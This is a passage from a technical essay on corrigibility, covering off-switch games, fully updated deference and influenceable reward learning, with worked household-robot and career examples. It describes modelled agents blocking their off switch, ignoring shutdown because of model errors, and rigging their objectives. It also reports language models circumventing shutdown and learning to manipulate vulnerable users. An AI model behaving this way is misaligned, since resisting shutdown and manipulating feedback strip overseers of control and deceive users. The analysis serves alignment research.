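Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, under either reward function. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1. Deferring beats acting only if p is below 0.9 and beats switching off only if p is above 0.1.

| Probability of R_c | Make the stew | Defer, owner never errs | Defer, owner errs 1 time in 10 | Best choice if owner errs |
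|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.881 | 7.62 | 8.81 | 7.81 | Defer |
| 0.982 | 9.64 | 9.82 | 8.82 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Act |

A robot that starts at 0.5 still defers after seeing its owner cook once, though by a narrow margin. After a second evening of cooking, it makes the stew without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only while it is more likely than the owner to be wrong. If the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2, the error rate is 0.119 and the threshold is 0.881. This is exactly the robot's belief after one evening of cooking, because that evening is as good evidence as the owner's answer would be.

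The robot defers for longer when the stakes are higher. If the stew were worth −100 under R_w, the robot would defer until p reached 0.989, so it would still ask after two evenings of cooking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from people's choices responding to U. The second is the expected loss if people overruled the robot at random. As the robot learns, σ shrinks and so does the gain. With a rational person and a mean of 4, cutting the standard deviation from 10 to 2 reduces Δ from 2.3 to about 0.02. With an unreliable person, Δ becomes negative. Their example is a self-driving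 car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car is nearly certain of its task and the toddler would use an off switch badly. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary distributions of belief and irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A confident robot will defer only if the human's answers are rarely wrong. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers Rob, an AI assistant that might book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves with probability 0.9 and the booking is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability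 ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob will book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. If the range were −40 to 60 instead, Rob would defer at any error rate up to about 31%.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by hearing it, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Deferring is worth only 39.7, because it commits Rob to obeying the answer. Good's theorem guarantees that free information won't harm an agent that can ignore it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that has committed to obey.

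Neth also argues that a robot may not value information, because it may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. For example, exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, so a realistic robot should have some doubt that it will update correctly. So no guarantee covers every design, but this doesn't show that robots would often refuse information. Misleading answers seem a more serious problem, because people often misstate what they want.

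### The problem of fully updated deference

The robot in the table reasoned correctly and stopped deferring because of what it had learned. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this behaviour. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, favours assistance games. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that the problem of fully updated deference undermines this approach.

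In this argument, the robot lets its owner stop it because the owner knows something about the reward function that the robot doesn't. But if the owner's choices reveal that information, the robot can learn it by watching and still make the final decision itself.

Suppose that switching the robot off is permanent and that the owner, working alone, would do the washing badly, for a reward of 4 an evening. The owner never errs, γ is 0.9, and the robot starts at p = 0.5. It proposes to make a stew every evening. If R_c is true, the owner agrees and the return is 100. If R_w is true, the owner reaches for the switch, and the return is 40 if the robot accepts being switched off. If it instead blocks the switch, infers R_w from the attempt and starts washing, the return is 100. Accepting the switch therefore averages 70 and blocking it averages 100, so the robot uses the owner's attempt as evidence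 but does not obey it.

The robot may have an incentive to avoid being switched off long before it has learned anything, because it can expect to become nearly certain which job it favours, even though it can't yet predict which one that will be. If it were off by then, it couldn't act on what it had learned. The same can be true of other agents that expect to learn their targets later.

Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't sustain deference either, because by the mean-reward identity the robot averages over it and acts as if it were certain of the average. Lasting deference is therefore hard to design, since the robot can learn from people's behaviour and then stop deferring if that behaviour is informative about the reward function, and has no reason to defer if it isn't. A commenter on the post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that a distribution over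 reward functions makes a difference only while there is still information to gain, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling.

A designer could try to keep the robot uncertain, for example by programming it to treat its evidence as noisier than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in their game. The robot was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior's. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

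### Whether deference ends at the right time

One reply is that a robot with a good prior stops deferring only when it should. If the prior gives the true reward function a positive probability and the behaviour model is right, the robot's probabilities are calibrated. If it gives R_c a probability of 0.982 on 1,000 evenings, making the stew would be the wrong choice on about 18 of them. An owner who errs one time in ten would choose wrongly on about 100. Overruling this owner prevents more mistakes than it causes, so the owner would presumably want the robot to do it. The robot was also right in the example of the blocked switch, and the owner's washing was done well.

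This reply is correct as far as it goes, but a correct prior is hard to specify. Designers wanted deference as a safeguard against specifying the objective badly. If deference works only when they have specified the prior and the behaviour model well, it doesn't protect against the errors that worried them. If designers had a prior that reliably led to the right reward function, they could update it on the evidence before building the agent and inspect the result.

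*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people, but no answer they give about it will make the AI reconsider the paperclips.

The same thing can happen in the household. Suppose the owner reached for the switch because they wanted a quiet house, and any housework is worth −10 to them. A robot that considers only R_c and R_w takes the attempt as proof of R_w. It then washes every evening and gets a return of −100, whereas switching off would have given 0.

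Now suppose the robot does consider this third possibility. After the owner reaches for the switch, the robot gives R_w probability q and the quiet house 1 − q, and it must either wash or accept the switch. Washing is worth 200q − 100 and accepting the switch is worth 40q, so the robot resists only if q is above 0.625. The threshold also depends on what happens after the shutdown, since people often switch a machine off to repair it. If a repaired robot would take over the washing the next evening, shutdown is worth 94 under R_w instead of 40, and the robot resists only if q is above 0.943. A broad prior and a good repair service can therefore keep the robot deferring for a long time, but both give it less reason to defer as it becomes certain.

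People might replace or retrain their agents before the agents have learned all they can, or research on human decision-making might improve fast enough to keep the behaviour models good enough for the agents that use them. Either would make the limiting case less important, but neither would remove the incentive that exists in that case.

### When the robot's model contains an error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a robot's model contains a programming error. In Carey's games, a person recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them. A parameter θ, which only the person knows, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. But with probability 0.1, the robot has a sign error in its reward function and believes the risky action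 is worth 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so no recommendation can change its choice. It causes the harm in the 5% of games where it is faulty and θ is 1. Those games contribute −2.5 to the average, and no game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown button partway through doesn't help, because the robot expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the instruction. The robot is uncertain about θ and updates on the evidence, but its uncertainty doesn't include the possibility of this error.

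Carey then considers a robot whose program forces it to obey a shutdown instruction. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. It fails if the robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, since a faulty robot prefers that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because the working robot then shuts down too. Another idea, *utility indifference*, is to give the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the robot leaves the button alone if avoiding it would slightly lower its reward, but avoids it if doing so would slightly raise its reward.

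The numbers are illustrative, so they don't indicate how common such failures would be, but the mechanism is general. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can have the same effect, and that earlier guarantees of obedience assumed a correct posterior. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot first obey orders, then check whether its model predicts them accurately. Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of error can still resist correction because of another. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified module than on the whole prior and reward model.

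### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

The original game assumes a single round, a rational person and no penalty for asking. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax these assumptions in turn. They call an agent *corrigible* if it gives people the chance to switch it off.

First, Freedman and Gleave let the game run for many rounds, say 100. The robot proposes an action and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would obey, since it now knows that the action is harmful. But with 99 rounds left, another action might be worth taking, so instead of shutting off, the robot does nothing for one round and then proposes the alternative. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by letting the person also answer "wait", meaning that this action is bad but another may be good. The robot can then infer from an instruction to shut off that it has nothing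 useful left to do. This remedy still depends on the person choosing correctly between the two answers.

Deciding when to ask or defer becomes harder when the robot proposes long plans, which people evaluate badly. A robot that knows this will sometimes ignore their instructions. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about small, simple steps. A commenter objects that small steps can also be hard to judge. For example, if an AI asked people to approve each bit it sent over the internet, they could not tell what the bits would do.

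Small steps also mean many questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would never do anything unwelcome, but its owner would soon stop using it. Suppose asking about the stew lowers the payoff by 1 and the owner errs one time in ten. Deferring is now worth 10p − 2, which beats acting only while p is below 0.8. The robot would then stop asking after a single evening of cooking. It might still obey an owner who told it to stop, so Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, an agent that disobeys usually pauses or asks again, and seldom carries out the action the person has just rejected. These examples are reassuring about human error and the burden of asking, but not about errors in the model, which lead Carey's robot to do what the person told it not to do.

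### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but still assume that the person is rational, asking carries no penalty, the game has one round, and both sides want the same thing. Even so, the robot sometimes does better by not deferring.

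In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
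| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, the average value is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is 2, so the person agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 overall. The best policy, worth 7/4, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. If the assistant could tell the person which type it had, the person could pick out the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2.

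Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, the incentives are less predictable. Giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. Letting the two communicate through a limited channel can also reduce deference, even though it never lowers the value they can achieve together.

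Private information causes a different failure when asking carries a penalty. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot can tell whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, which makes the grab worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so she would approve it if the robot asked. The robot finds that the shelf is broken, but because asking carries a penalty of 100 and it expects her to approve, it goes ahead without asking and the shelf collapses.

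Both sides want to avoid this failure, and it disappears if the operator takes a question as a sign of danger. Before inspecting the shelf, the robot assigns a 50% chance to the operator having the preferences described here. If the operator understands questions this way, asking whenever the shelf is broken is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. Tong also finds that repeated rounds can help, because the operator learns from accidents and from the robot's questions.

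The same point applies to signals from the person to the robot. In the block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot that expected a person to build as if alone then built the wrong shape. If the wanted shape has prior probability b, its posterior probability after the most helpful action can't exceed 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this bound is below 1/2, and the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever the person does next. With b = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02.

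A robot that expects informative actions has no such ceiling, and its posterior for the right shape approaches 1 from any prior above zero as the assumed rationality grows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if each goal has its own distinguishing actions and the person loses nothing by choosing one of them. With less than perfect rationality, a strong prior can still outweigh the evidence from the person's actions. The person also has to know that the robot reads actions this way, or at least behave as if they did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is more responsive to people even when this assumption is inaccurate. They call the result corrigible, but this means only that the person can direct the robot to any goal in the candidate set, not that the robot will accept correction outside that set.

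### Deference that can outlast learning

All the incentives above come from uncertainty that the robot might resolve. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine how far these incentives hold when people are modelled more realistically. Wängberg and colleagues had earlier modelled an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues instead assume that people struggle to tell similar options apart. In one example, a person compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate the person's tastes, with a margin of error, and then decides whether to try a new recipe, do nothing or let the person decide.

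They prove that when the person's comparisons are noisy, the robot will defer only if it represents its uncertainty about the person's tastes. A standard neural network that outputs a single estimate therefore has no reason to defer to such a person. Representing uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because it may still be confident enough to act.

People may also hesitate because two options are incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently each time. If the robot treats the owner's changing answers about the stew as a 50% error rate, deferring is worth 10p − 5, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot then stops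 consulting the owner on the question the owner finds hardest. Training methods that require people to pick the better of two answers build in the same mistake of treating incomparability as error.

The remedy is to allow *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the owner values dinner and clean clothes but has no rate of exchange between them. Scored on dinner and then clothes, cooking gets (10, 0), washing gets (0, 10), and doing half of each gets (6, 6). Doing nothing gets (0, 0), so the robot can reject it without asking. Between any two of the other three options, each is better on one count, so the robot can leave that choice to the owner. Even a fully updated robot would have this reason to defer, because the owner's own preferences leave the three options unranked and more evidence won't change that.

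This gives the robot a more lasting reason to defer than uncertainty does, but only for choices the person's own values leave open. If the owner clearly prefers cooking and the robot knows it, incomparability provides no reason to ask. The robot also needs a rule to consult the owner about unranked options, because incomplete preferences alone would permit it to pick one arbitrarily. And if it wrongly concludes that one option is better, it has no reason to leave the choice open.

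Shutdown needs something stronger. Thornley proved that an agent with ordinary preferences, if it is discriminating enough to be useful, will often prefer that its shutdown button be in one state or the other, and will act to bring that state about. If the robot only adds a bonus of 50 for obeying a shutdown instruction to its task rewards, it will disobey whenever continuing is worth more than 50. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the instruction *lexical priority*, so that the robot compares options by obedience first and uses task reward only to break ties. No finite task reward can then justify disobedience. The preference has to depend on what the person says, so that the robot doesn't try to get itself switched off when nobody has asked.

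The problem already arises in practice. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Lexical priority would remove the incentive to do so, but the designer must define obedience carefully. If the robot also gave absolute priority to the *chance* of obeying future instructions, it would give up any amount of useful work to raise that chance slightly, and might guard its switch every evening instead of cooking. The designer imposes lexical priority directly, as in Carey's robot with the forced shutdown, so it doesn't come from uncertainty about the reward function. It works only if the robot correctly recognises the instruction.

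## Checking whether the learner can influence what it learns

An agent that learns its reward function while it works, unlike one that learns from a fixed record of behaviour, can change the evidence it learns from, because its actions affect what people later say and do. It may then have a reason to steer the evidence towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

Suppose the household robot can ask its owner which job they want, and its designer has programmed it to treat the first answer as final. The owner says "cook" before dinner and "wash" after it. The washing machine is worn out, so washing earns only 4 under R_w, while cooking still earns 10 under R_c. A robot that knows all this asks before dinner, becomes certain of R_c and earns 10. The owner answers honestly and the robot follows its program, but the robot has chosen its own objective by choosing when to ask.

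*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes several ways an agent could influence what it learns. It could question people when they are tired, or ask them leading questions. In an extreme case, it could take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

### Learning processes and environments

Five years later, Armstrong and colleagues defined this problem precisely. A *history* h is the full record of an agent's actions and observations. An *environment* μ gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. "Environment" is broader here than it usually is in IRL, because μ includes the people in the environment and how they would answer questions. An owner who would say "cook" and one who would say "wash" therefore belong to different environments. The agent has a prior ξ over environments and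 updates it by Bayes' rule to P(μ|h,ξ).

A *learning process* ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, P(R|h,ρ). Bayesian IRL is a learning process, and so is "trust the first answer". If R(h) is the total reward that R gives to a history, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h|π,ξ) Σ_R P(R|h,ρ) R(h).

The agent scores each history using the reward functions it would believe in at the end of that history. Its actions therefore affect the score both by changing what happens and by changing which reward functions the agent uses to score it.

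Ideally, the right reward function would depend only on the environment. Write P(R|η,μ) for the probability that R is right if the environment is μ, where η is a map from environments to reward functions. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some η reproduces it on every history:

P(R|h,ρ) = Σ_μ P(R|η,μ) P(μ|h,ξ).

The agent's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment.

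A weaker condition concerns only averages. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the mean reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's expected posterior over environments equals its current beliefs, whichever policy it follows.

### One question under three priors

In the main example of Armstrong and colleagues, a child is unsure whether to follow R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child can get a reward of 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. All rows of the table share this learning process and differ only in the child's prior over environments.

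| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of R_B if it asks the mother | Chance of R_B if it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even chances | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

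If the parents are sure to agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and asking either of them reveals it. The map η assigns R_B to the environment where both would say "banker" and R_D to the one where both would say "doctor".

If the answers are independent, the child can't raise its chance of learning R_B, but it can choose whose opinion counts. No η can reproduce this. Take the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, and one who asks the father becomes certain of R_D, so η would have to give both reward functions probability 1 in the same environment, which is impossible.

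If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", its prior over environments is trivial. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing new from her answer, but the answer determines its reward function.

### What a trivial prior over environments implies

Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to a single environment μ₀. Its posterior over environments is then also 1 for μ₀ after any history that can happen, so only one term of the sum over environments remains:

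P(R|h,η,ξ) = P(R|η,μ₀).

The right-hand side no longer depends on the history, so an uninfluenceable process assigns the same probabilities to reward functions after every possible history. The agent therefore has nothing left to learn about its reward.

The agent can still be uncertain about its reward function, whereas a trivial prior over rewards would make it certain. A robot might know exactly how its owner would respond to every question and every dinner, while η still gives R_c and R_w probability 1/2 each because none of those responses shows which is right. The robot then can't reduce its remaining uncertainty, so it acts on the mean reward and, with the original rewards, does half of each job.

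Suppose a learning process gives different answers on different possible histories, even though the prior is trivial. If μ₀ is deterministic, the agent's actions fix everything it will observe. Two possible histories can then differ only because the agent acted differently, so the process's answers must depend on the agent's actions. This is the case for the child who knows what both parents will say.

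If μ₀ involves chance, the process could be responding to that instead. A child might know everything about its family but not how a fair coin will land, and choose its career by flipping the coin. We can describe this as one environment containing a random coin, which makes the prior trivial. We can also describe it as two deterministic environments with probability 1/2 each, where the coin reveals which one the child is in. Whether a prior over environments is trivial therefore depends on how the designer describes chance, much as whether a prior over rewards is flat depends on how the designer describes the rewards.

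With a single deterministic environment, almost nothing corresponds to the middle row of the career table. Each fixed plan leads to exactly one history, so a process is unriggable only if every possible history ends with the same mean reward. The agent can then influence at most the spread of its beliefs around that mean, and that spread does not affect how it ranks policies.

A designer could turn this into a test by giving the learner full knowledge of a simulated deterministic environment and varying the learner's plan. The learner will reach the same probabilities under every plan if it combines η with its beliefs about the environment, but not if it follows a fixed rule, such as staying at 1/2 until someone answers.

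### Forecasting the final posterior

To plan partway through a history, an agent needs an estimate of its reward function. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* supplies one, called the *reward-learning prior*. Unlike a prior in the usual sense, this is the agent's estimate, given what it has seen so far, of the posterior over reward functions that it will hold at the end of the history. The two coincide once the history is complete.

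A consistent forecast can't change in a predictable direction. If the agent expected its forecast to rise tomorrow, it should raise the forecast today. For an uninfluenceable process, this gives

P(R|h) = Σ_o P(o|h,a) P(R|h,a,o)

for every action a, where o runs over the possible next observations. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*. After one evening of cooking, for instance, the household robot gives R_c probability 0.881. It expects the owner to cook again with probability 0.790, which would raise this to 0.982, and to wash with probability 0.210, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.790 × 0.982 + 0.210 × 0.5 = 0.881.

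*Martingale Score* (2025) uses departures from this property to measure how much a language model's reasoning predictably reinforces what it already leaned towards. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which also studies language models, adds that successive beliefs with this property are guaranteed to converge to a limit. A reward learner's earlier probabilities are forecasts of that limit.

With a riggable process, no single forecast works for every plan. The child who knows how each parent will answer should forecast R_B if it plans to ask its mother and R_D if it plans to ask its father. If it keeps its belief at 1/2 until it has asked, it can predict exactly how that belief will change.

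Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example shows the harm this can do. An agent gives probability 1/2 to a utility function that counts cakes and 1/2 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which utility function is right. If it doesn't know what the answer will be, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

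Now suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its program keeps the probabilities at 1/2 until it hears the answer. Asking is worth 1, because the agent would then bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. A programming error can have the same effect even when the agent doesn't know the answer. If it uses its present probabilities to score what it will do after asking, asking appears to be worth only 1.

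Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action change the expected probability of any utility function, a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. This resembles the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which holds roughly that someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now. Under this condition, an agent that knew the answer would be "cake" would already be certain of that answer and would bake a cake.

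An agent can still have a reason to avoid information even when its actions don't change the expected probability of each reward function. Suppose cake and death each have an expected probability of 1/2 of being the right thing to produce, whatever the agent does. The agent can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about which is right, it makes three of the easier one, for an expected reward of 1.5. If it consults a reliable source that will tell it the harder one is right, it makes one of that, for a reward of 1. The agent therefore avoids the source because it expects more reward without it.

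Armstrong therefore requires that the agent's actions not change the expected probabilities of the reward functions, conditional on any fact, such as "cake is easier". A complete description of the environment is also a fact, so the requirement must hold conditional on that description too. This is close to the later definition of an uninfluenceable process.

### What influence can cost

Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example with the same weakness. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, or plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions, but not the sides. Either way, each reward function has probability 1/2, so their average doesn't change and the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps them gets 1 for losing, which is much easier to arrange than winning. It therefore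 pursues the opposite of the intended goal.

A riggable process can lead the learner to take an action that is worse under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both R_B and R_D, and the child still knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him yields 1, so the child asks her. But asking him would have been better under both reward functions, giving 10 instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D. The child asks her anyway because her answer leads it to learn R_B, which gives larger rewards.

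Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, and prove that an agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never does it. They also prove a partial converse. If a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions would make an optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, and each average of reward functions with the same average of their replacements, but doesn't change the rule for updating on histories. So a riggable process may look harmless with its present reward functions and fail badly with others.

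A further theorem connects the two conditions. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that has the same mean reward after every history. In the career example with independent answers, the required η is:

| What the parents would say | Reward function assigned by η |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |
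| One of each | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third reward functions is R_B, as the original process requires. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

The theorem is mathematically useful but less reassuring than it might seem. Nobody would naturally describe the child's aims as 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, which penalises success as a doctor. The theorem also covers the chess agent, because we can treat the coin tossed after a reversal as a different coin from the one tossed otherwise. So the behaviour that reverses the goal is also optimal for some uninfluenceable process. A designer still needs to know which facts determine the reward function and whether those facts should determine it.

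### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one and put it there itself. If they instead specify the reward function that would have been in the envelope had they never switched the agent on, the agent can't change it by forging the note.

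To apply this in general, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines

P(R|η₀,μ) = Σ_h P(h|π₀,μ) P(R|h,ρ).

In each environment, the right reward function is the one that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed π₀. The agent can act differently, but its actions no longer affect which reward function is right. For the household robot, π₀ might be to ask the owner at noon. Asking just before dinner would then be useful only as evidence of what the owner would have said at noon.

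*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats this remedy as one of a wider family of methods. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", and the objective excludes any benefit the agent could gain by changing that part. In the counterfactual remedy, the delicate part is the reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a grid of twelve squares. The father, the money and a stethoscope are each one step from the start, and the mother is two steps away. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and every move subtracts 0.1. The standard agent gives each reward function probability 1/2 until it reaches a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual agent uses "go straight to the mother" as its default policy, so the mother's opinion defines the true reward. Both agents learned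 their policies by trial and error.

| Prior over the parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
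| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two priors are trivial, and they lead the standard agent into opposite mistakes. In the first case, it makes four extra moves to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer can move it from 1/2 to certainty. In the second, it avoids both parents, because hearing "doctor" would leave it with a reward of 1 instead of half the reward for the money. The counterfactual agent has nothing to learn in either case and goes directly to the right square.

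When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and then the agent follows the wrong advice and earns −0.3. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and does better. When the parents are sure to agree, the counterfactual agent also asks the father, since his answer reveals what the mother would have said.

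These results assume the mother's opinion is correct. If the default policy were to visit the father, the counterfactual agent would head for the stethoscope in the first case and earn −0.1 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing whose opinion it learns from, but the designer still has to choose a default policy that consults a good source.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's prior. An agent that wrongly believes its parents always agree sees no way to influence its reward, so it asks whichever parent is closer. If the parents disagree, the agent unintentionally determines its career by choosing which one to ask. An uninfluenceable process removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the answer, but if the prior is wrong, the answer can still depend on the agent's actions.

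### Learning directly or counterfactually

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the counterfactual approach with *direct learning*, the approach used in assistance games. In direct learning, the agent treats people's behaviour as evidence about a hidden reward function. The agent can't change that function, so under the paper's assumptions its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

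Direct learning depends heavily on the prior and on a behaviour model that the agent can't learn from experience. The usual Boltzmann model describes people who act freely. If the robot pressures its owner into saying "cook", it will treat the answer as ordinary evidence for R_c unless the designer has included the effect of pressure in the model.

A counterfactual agent avoids part of this problem, because it can learn from experience what leads people to give instructions and then predict what they would have said under the default policy. But it may ignore a correction. Suppose the robot sets off the smoke alarm while frying food, and its owner tells it to stop. Under a default policy of standing still, there would have been no smoke and no instruction, so the robot may disregard what the owner now wants.

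Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, and neither limits how the agent does so. A robot could question its owner forcefully or for hours without changing the answer it expects on average.

A third design has the agent plan with its current reward function, as if that function would never change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a robot that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user will correct the error if the robot passes by, and the robot can also change the settings itself. A standard agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward. An agent that foresees the correction and aims to keep its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if nothing will change has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings,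 so the user corrects it on its way and it collects diamonds.

This agent doesn't prepare for changes in its objective, whereas an uninfluenceable learner can plan for several possible reward functions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests combining the two approaches in an agent that learns its reward by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will replace that process. People can then replace the process if it starts to go wrong, and the agent has no incentive to stop them.

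### When the evidence comes from people

Most practical learning processes rely on feedback from people who react to what the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, the designer must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

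Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to detect from average behaviour. The users were simulated and the models had no explicit posterior over reward functions, but the incentive is the same as the household robot's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current training on human feedback may reward manipulation in this way.

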